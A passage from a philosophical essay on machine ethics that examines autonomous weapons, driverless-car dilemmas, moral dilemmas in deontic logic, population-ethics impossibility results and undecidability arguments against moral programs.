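That prediction now looks wrong, because a current language model will probably suggest asking somebody else to water the geraniums. Groff and Symons also argue that a machine trained on one set of cases about respect and another about fairness would need a third set to learn which principle takes priority, and perhaps a fourth to rank that training against the rest. But engineers can instead train a network on whole cases that involve both principles, so that it learns the trade-off along with everything else.

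Groff and Symons's deeper reason for their view is that practical wisdom is by definition not a matter of regularities. If so, no amount of good behaviour could show that a machine had it. They also accept that their conclusion matters much less if Kantians or utilitarians are right about ethics.

Learned systems are much less useful to anyone who wants the choice settled in advance. A network might slow down for the violent passenger and speed up for the police officer, even if neither case appeared in its training. But because nobody had stated how to handle those cases, nobody could have told the neighbour or the officer beforehand what the car would do.

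Testing shows how reliable a network is only on cases like those tested. If it makes no mistakes in 3,000 randomly chosen cases, engineers can be 95% confident that it goes wrong in fewer than about one in a thousand cases of the same kind. McDowell's awkward cases are the ones nobody thought of, so they are unlikely to be in the test.

### Three kinds of mistake

It may sometimes be reasonable to rely on a machine even if no machine can exercise moral judgement. A traffic light will hold a woman in labour at an empty junction, but we don't conclude from this that police officers should replace traffic lights.

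Purves and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake. An empirical mistake is about the facts, as when a soldier takes a farmer's rake for a rifle. A moral mistake is a wrong judgement made with the right facts, such as bombing a full block of flats to destroy one parked truck. A practical mistake is a good decision carried out badly, such as calling off an attack a second too late. They concede that machines may come to make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people, but expect machines to keep making moral ones.

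Danaher uses the concession to set up a comparison with invented percentages. A human soldier has sound moral judgement but is slow and often misreads the battlefield, and so picks a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time. An autonomous weapon can't use moral reasons, but it is fast and accurate and picks an inappropriate target only 5% of the time. Danaher doubts that sound judgement alone is reason to prefer the soldier. The same question lies behind Arkin's claim that machines could behave better than soldiers.

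Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier would choose 200 wrong targets and the machine 50. The soldier would still do less harm overall if the machine's mistakes were on average more than four times as bad, for instance because it bombed crowded buildings while the soldier shot at single suspects. An army with cheap machines might also launch 5,000 attacks where it would have sent soldiers on 1,000. At the same 5% error rate, the machines would then choose 250 wrong targets, compared with the soldiers' 200. The comparison also leaves out a third option, a soldier who uses the machine's sensors to find targets but decides personally whether to fire.

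Still, if the rates were real and nothing else differed, I can't see how one could defend the extra 150 mistakes to the people who suffered them. Purves and colleagues more or less agree. They say their reason against autonomous weapons always applies but can be outweighed, and that it might be outweighed if the weapons acted much more morally than human soldiers.

### Acting for the right reasons

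Their second objection would apply even to a machine that never chose a wrong target. They argue that a decision to kill someone must be made for the right reasons, and that a machine doesn't act for reasons at all. On the accounts they favour, taking something as a reason requires beliefs or something like them, and they think software has none.

The reasons for an act can change what kind of act it is. Purves and colleagues borrow an example in which someone gives Mary flowers. The gift is generous if the aim is to cheer her up but spiteful if the aim is to make her boyfriend jealous, although the flowers are the same. Just war theory requires a state to go to war with the right intention, and Purves and colleagues extend this requirement to each decision to kill during the war.

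Purves and colleagues support this with the case of a sociopathic soldier, which Dombrovszki (2021) quotes at length in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The soldier takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he doesn't treat harm to others as a reason to avoid an act. When his country is invaded, he joins the army defending it, perhaps because he likes following orders. He kills many enemy soldiers, always within the rules on distinction and proportionality. Purves and colleagues think anyone troubled by sending this man to war should be just as troubled by sending an autonomous weapon.

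Most people probably are troubled by him, but it isn't clear that his reasons are what trouble them. In ordinary life, a man who doesn't care whether he hurts people is dangerous once nobody is giving him orders. In the example he keeps to the law, which rules this danger out, but people may react to him without taking that into account. If they are really worried about what he would do in a situation his orders didn't cover, they are worried about reliability, and better evidence about a machine's behaviour could in principle reduce that worry.

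*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers often fall short of the ideal. On this view, a weapon that can't act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably act for the right ones but may not. This is a good answer to anyone who compares machines with ideal soldiers, but the same reasoning seems to favour an army of sociopaths over an ordinary one, because sociopaths aren't cruel or vengeful either.

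Dombrovszki says that the resemblance to a sociopath is deliberate, because armies want machines that follow orders without emotion. Dombrovszki also thinks it may be enough for commanders to have the right intentions, since the chain of command makes them responsible. This second claim goes too far, because soldiers who knowingly carry out a plainly criminal order can also be guilty of a war crime. The law therefore requires some judgement from both the person who fires and the person who gave the order.

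Landmines are a better test of how much the right reasons matter. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it. A mine that could recognise and spare civilians would in some sense choose whom to kill, but without the right reasons. Purves and colleagues accept that their argument counts against the second mine and not the first, and that the second would be better at sparing civilians. That improvement surely matters much more than the objection to a family that has to cross the field. The objection may identify something bad about killing by machine, but apparently nothing bad enough to justify many additional deaths.

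### Does the objection condemn driverless cars?

A car that chooses between a cyclist and a wall doesn't act for moral reasons either. Purves and colleagues hope to object to autonomous weapons but not driverless cars, and they offer two differences between them. Cars have a peaceful purpose, and life-or-death decisions are not part of their everyday use. Cars would also rarely make such decisions, which weapons would make constantly. But Purves and colleagues don't insist on the distinction, and say it is plausible that no autonomous system could meet the standard we should set for machines that decide about life and death.

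Dombrovszki finds both differences weak. A weapon in a just war also has a good purpose, which is to protect innocent people and end the war sooner. Soldiers are legitimate targets, so only accidental civilian deaths should count towards frequency, and on that measure cars and weapons are much closer. The point about purpose is fair, but the one about frequency misses the objection. The sociopath kills only legitimate targets, and his case is still supposed to trouble us. If killing without the right reasons is wrong in itself, every enemy soldier the weapon kills counts, and the difference in frequency from cars is very large.

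How often dilemmas occur doesn't matter once the car is in one, though. A better defence of automating the car's choice is that the human driver wouldn't have acted for moral reasons either. Someone with half a second to react swerves or brakes by reflex, so a program that takes over doesn't replace anyone's moral judgement. A soldier who watches a building for an hour before deciding whether to attack has time to think about the people inside, so there is more to lose by automating that decision.

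The people who write the program also have time to think. Purves and colleagues admit that asking what a driverless car should do can sound as confused as asking what an avalanche should do, and that it may be more precise to ask how programmers should have designed the car. Engineers who program a car to count every death equally because they believe every life matters equally have acted for a good reason, even though they did so months before the crash. But if a network that learned to steer from recordings of human drivers hits a cyclist, nobody decided that it should, for good reasons or bad ones.

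## Can logic or computability theory show that no program always chooses rightly?

McDowell's claim that a moral code always has further exceptions is an unproven view about ethics. Two other arguments against moral programs look more mathematical. The argument from logic is that some situations contain no right action, so a program does wrong whatever it selects. The argument from computability is that even when a right action exists, a theorem shows that no program can find it every time.

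### Situations with no right action

A car can harm someone without acting wrongly if every alternative is worse. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines it, a choice is a genuine moral dilemma only if a person is required to do each of two things, can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will die, and both will die if she refuses. Ranking her duties wouldn't help her choose, because she has the same duty to each child.

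Suppose there is no wall at the crossing, so the car must hit either the three pedestrians or the cyclist. Let A be "spare the pedestrians", B be "spare the cyclist", and O mean "ought to". Anyone who calls this a genuine dilemma accepts three statements:

1. O(A)
2. O(B)
3. A and B are not possible together.

These don't yet contradict each other. The contradiction needs two further principles, both plausible. Agglomeration is the principle that if you ought to do one thing and ought to do another, you ought to do both. "Ought implies can" is the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. They give:

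4. O(A and B), from 1, 2 and agglomeration
5. Not O(A and B), from 3 and "ought implies can"

Statement 3 is a physical fact about tyres and distances, so we have to reject a different assumption. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, argues that anyone who accepts genuine dilemmas has to abandon a plausible principle.

Opponents of dilemmas reject statement 1 or 2. They think one duty overrides the other or, if the two are equally strong, that the only duty is to spare one group or the other. We already think this way about someone who can save only one of two drowning strangers. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) similarly denies that choosing among equally needy people is a genuine dilemma, since failing to give someone a benefit isn't always wrong. That argument applies better to a rescue robot than to a car, because a car that hits the cyclist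 has injured someone.

Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, kept both duties and gave up agglomeration in a 1965 essay. He thought that a person in such a conflict believes they ought to do each thing, but not that they ought to do both. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, objects that we often need to combine duties. Suppose Smith ought to fight in the army or do alternative service, and as a pacifist ought not to fight. We can't derive the conclusion that Smith ought to do alternative service without combining the two duties. Beirlaen would therefore let duties combine whenever it is possible to fulfil both.

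Even with this repair, a contradiction can return if duties extend to whatever a required act makes unavoidable. Sparing the cyclist means hitting the pedestrians, so the car would have a duty to hit the pedestrians, whom it also ought to spare. Defenders of dilemmas commonly deny that duties extend this far, and Beirlaen needs to deny it too. Otherwise, a car that ought to spare the pedestrians also ought to "spare the pedestrians or switch on the radio". It can do that while sparing the cyclist, so this duty combines with the duty to spare the cyclist. But the car can't spare both the cyclist and the pedestrians, so it can fulfil the combined duty only by switching on the radio, and would therefore have a duty to do so.

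E. J. Lemmon gave up "ought implies can" instead, which leaves the car's designers with a duty that no car could fulfil. Ruth Barcan Marcus, an American logician, argued in 1980 that dilemmas don't show our rules to be inconsistent. She counted a set of rules as consistent if, in some possible world, people can obey all of them in all circumstances. "Never hit a pedestrian" and "never hit a cyclist" pass this test, because we can imagine a world where cars always stop in time. Marcus added that we should arrange our lives and institutions so that such conflicts arise less often, which gives carmakers a reason to program cars to slow down near parked vans.

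Williams and Marcus also appealed to guilt, arguing that if guilt would be appropriate whichever child Sophie saved, she must do wrong either way. But an army medic who amputates a leg with too little anaesthetic can feel intense regret without having done wrong. Someone who calls Sophie's feeling guilt instead of regret is already assuming that she did wrong.

A program can select an action whichever of these positions is correct. A planner with slack variables, for example, will still break its rules by as little as it can. A program that takes the best available option has chosen rightly if the opponents of dilemmas are right, but it leaves a duty unmet if Williams is right, and the company may then owe the victim's family an apology and compensation. The company may owe these even if Williams is wrong, since W. D. Ross thought we should make amends even for a promise we were right to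 break. A perfectly good human driver would also do wrong in a genuine dilemma, so the existence of such cases is no reason to prefer a human to a program.

### Harms that no scale can rank

Some arguments that moral dilemmas exist start from values instead of duties. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* discusses Thomas Nagel's view that values have different sources, which we cannot always compare, so some conflicts may have no resolution.

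Two harms are incomparable if neither is worse and they are not equally bad. Suppose a car must either blind one person or paralyse another, and you can't say which would be worse. If the two harms were equally bad, adding a broken finger to the blindness would make paralysis the lesser harm. But many people would still be undecided, which suggests that the harms weren't equal.

A cost function can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is lower. Engineers could give the program several cost functions and count an option as better only when all of them agree. When they disagree, the program will need another way to choose. The philosopher Ruth Chang proposes that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for a human. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) doubts that this is always necessary, since people have long relied on algorithms that can't recognise hard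 choices, and waiting for a human often defeats the purpose of automation.

The car at the crossing has no time to wait, but it can choose at random. It would have to do so once and keep the result, because a planner that chose again in every cycle might swerve back and forth. If the harms are incomparable, neither choice is a mistake, so incomparability doesn't show that the program chose wrongly.

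A more formal challenge comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy certain sets of plausible conditions. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applies these results to machines' objectives. The simplest result involves four worlds. The numbers here are invented, and a welfare of 1 means a life barely worth living.

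| World | Inhabitants |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 people at welfare 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 people at 101, and 200,000 at 1 |
| 3 | 201,000 people at 2 |
| 4 | 201,000 people at 3 |

World 2 seems no worse than world 1, since the original thousand are better off and the newcomers have lives worth living. World 3 seems at least as good as world 2, because it is perfectly equal and nearly everybody gains. World 4 is better than world 3 for everyone. So world 4 is better than world 1. But many people think a population of flourishing people is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, and on that view world 4 can't be better.

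A machine that gives each world a single number must get at least one of these four comparisons wrong. Eckersley proposes making the machine uncertain about some of them. At least two must be uncertain, because three certain comparisons would settle the fourth. The machine could also assign probabilities to different rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the four comparisons, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. In a cycle of n comparisons, at least one must be 1/n or more.

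This matters for a government program that affects how many people will live and how well, but much less for a car. The rule "Minimise expected deaths" ranks the options at the crossing without a cycle. It may be the wrong criterion, but Arrhenius's theorem doesn't show that. Eckersley thinks trolley cases for cars have arguably had too much attention, and worries more about autonomous weapons and systems that allocate medical care. Eckersley wants such high-stakes systems to be uncertain in some cases and to respond, for example, by asking for supervision, choosing at random or doing nothing.

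### Four trolleys and a signal engineer

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) try to construct a case with a clearly right choice that a machine can't always find. They approach it through four versions of the trolley problem.

They begin with a trolley that is running towards some children, but that you can divert towards workmen. They say neither choice is absolutely right.

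In the next version, the trolley is heading for an abandoned track where it will slow down safely. A notorious villain is standing at the switch, ready to send it towards the workmen, and you can stop her only by shooting her. You don't know that she is just then deciding to renounce evil. In a variation, she pulls the lever, but the switch has rusted and won't move. It would be right not to shoot in either case, but a person would have as much trouble knowing this as a robot, because the villain's decision is still open in the first case and the rust is out of sight in the second.

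In the last version, the railway installs an automatic switch, and its engineer is the same villain, who says she has reformed. She delivers the software in person and hands over all the code. A robot must detain her while it checks whether any possible input would make the software send a train onto a track where people are working. If none would, the robot must release her and let her install it; otherwise, it must keep her in custody. The code determines the right answer, and the robot has all the information and unlimited time. Englert and colleagues prove that, even so, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program the engineer might write.

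### The proof

The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually finish or run forever. Running the program answers the question only if the program finishes, because one that is still going after a year might finish the next day.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve this problem in every case. Suppose there were such a program, H. We could then write another program, T, which takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If H returns "yes", T loops forever. If H returns "no", T stops.

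We now run T on its own text. If T finishes, H must have returned "no", so H was wrong. If T runs forever because H returned "yes", H was also wrong. If H never returned anything, it failed to solve the problem. H fails in every case, so it can't exist.

To apply this to the railway, take any program P and any input y. The engineer can write signal software that measures the length n of its own input, runs P on y for n steps, and sends the train towards the workmen only if P has finished by then. This software is dangerous if and only if P eventually finishes. A robot that could always recognise dangerous signal software could therefore solve the halting problem.

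The engineer may also promise that her software runs in linear time, meaning that it finishes within c·n + c steps for some fixed number c. The promise is true and rules out endless loops, but it doesn't help the robot. If P finishes after exactly a million steps, the software behaves perfectly on every input shorter than a million symbols and sends the train towards the workmen on longer ones.

For example, P could search for positive whole numbers that satisfy aᵏ + bᵏ = cᵏ with k at least 3, and stop if it finds any. Pierre de Fermat claimed in the seventeenth century that there are none, and Andrew Wiles first proved this claim, known as Fermat's last theorem, in 1994. A robot facing this choice in 1990 would have had to prove the theorem itself before it could release the engineer.

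Englert and colleagues also give a military version. Terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving convoys, so an army sends drones to land on suspicious vehicles and inspect their autopilots. A drone must use deadly force if and only if the software is malicious. No program could make this decision correctly for all possible autopilots.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to judge. Any given algorithm will fail on some programs, though a different algorithm may handle those. For example, a robot that had Wiles's proof could release the engineer in the Fermat case.

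The theorem also concerns inspecting other people's software, which is a different task from choosing whom to hit. At the crossing, the car compares 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and picks the lowest. These estimates may be wrong and the criterion may be indefensible, but the calculation always ends. Englert and colleagues concede that their cases might be rare and artificial, though they add that it is hard to define "most cases" when there are infinitely many. They make no claim about whether a human guard would do better than the robot. If human reasoning is a kind of computation, the guard has the same limitation.

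Many broader claims about AI rest on a generalisation called Rice's theorem. It concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly tell whether any given program has it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves this with the same kind of argument, building a program that has the property only if another program halts. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) concludes that automated code review and checks on whether AI systems are "aligned" can never give total guarantees. That is true of a checker that must handle any program, but it is too strong a claim about the software in one particular car. Brennan (2023), in *AI Ethical Compliance is Undecidable*, grants that we can decide whether some AI systems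 comply on some inputs.

Engineers don't have to accept arbitrary programs. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) recommend building systems from parts already proved safe and forcing them to stop after a fixed number of steps. If a program always stops and its input has a fixed size, a checker can in principle try every input. Suppose the signal software reacts only to 40 yes-or-no readings and keeps no memory of earlier ones. A computer testing a million combinations per second would get through all 1.1 trillion or so in about 13 days. With 100 readings, the same test would take far longer than the age of the universe. The obstacle is then the time needed for checking, which a better method might reduce, and not undecidability.

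The robot could also demand a proof that the software is safe. Checking such a proof step by step is routine, though finding one may be very hard. Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers of such machines supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. Railway engineers have worked this way for decades. The safety-critical software for the driverless line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in 1998, came with machine-checked proofs. A robot that rejected all unproved software would sometimes turn away a good program. The thought experiment counts this as a moral failure because the robot must let an honest engineer install her work. In practice, the robot would not need to lock up the engineer, and the railway would only have to keep its old switch a little longer.

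A proof of this kind shows only that the software meets its specification, not that the specification is morally right.

Melo and colleagues also suggest a filter that checks each output of an AI system and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default. They assume that every input has at least one acceptable output. This assumption fails at the crossing if the filter rejects every action likely to injure someone.

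### When the answer comes too late

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that Rice's theorem may not apply to whether a machine is moral. The theorem covers only what a program computes, but morality may also depend on how long the program takes. Fox imagines an automated bus with twenty schoolchildren on board and less than a second to choose. It can go over a 400-metre cliff, hit a cyclist at 30 km/h, or hit a car full of elderly people head-on at the equivalent of 65 km/h. If the program takes too long to choose, the bus goes over the cliff, however good the eventual answer would have been.

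Fox concludes only that the question might be decidable. The signal engineer shows that a time limit doesn't automatically make it decidable, because a linear time limit grows with the length of the input. A fixed deadline, such as one second, does help, at least if the checker has a definite test for acceptable answers, because a program can read only so much in a second and there are then finitely many inputs to check.

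Limited time is a more realistic problem for cars than undecidability. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes moral problems by their breadth, meaning how many beings count, and their depth, meaning how much reasoning it takes to work out how those beings affect one another. It argues that any decision-maker with limited resources has to trade one against the other. A planner that compares 1,000 paths, checking 20 road users at 50 moments along each, makes a million risk estimates per cycle. If it has no time for more and the number of road users doubles, it must consider half as many paths or look less far ahead. It may then miss the best option, which even a slower computer could have found with an extra minute.

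### Does the halting problem rule out moral machines?

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) draws a much stronger conclusion, that machines that learn their moral principles from data cannot be moral agents. In the main example, a military drone has locked onto an airbase when civilians gather nearby, apparently as human shields. The drone must reconsider, and if it never reaches a new decision, it will carry out the strike it had already chosen. Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would determine in advance whether the drone will reach a decision or calculate forever. The halting problem supposedly makes this machine impossible. Passamonti concludes that the drone isn't a moral agent, on the grounds that a moral agent must be able to decide in every situation.

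The halting problem rules out a checker that works for every possible program, but the army only needs one that works for its own drone. Learned systems are often the easiest to check for endless loops. Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications and then stops. A language model that reasons in words could in principle go on indefinitely, but engineers can limit how many words it produces.

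Passamonti's drone is dangerous mainly because its designers made striking the default. They could instead have made it break off unless the program confirmed the attack in the last half-second. This would protect the civilians if the program never finished calculating, but not if it wrongly confirmed the attack. A time limit would help Fox's bus less, because its designers would still have to choose a default between the cyclist and the oncoming car.

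Passamonti acknowledges that the drone may be able to make many of its decisions, and leaves open whether the argument extends to machines with explicit, hand-written rules. But the standard this sets for moral agency is still too high. Passamonti says a human operator would always reach a decision, even if only to carry on with the attack, but offers no proof. People panic, freeze and lose consciousness. The driver in Thomson's version of the trolley problem has fainted, and nobody concludes from this that tram drivers can't be moral agents.
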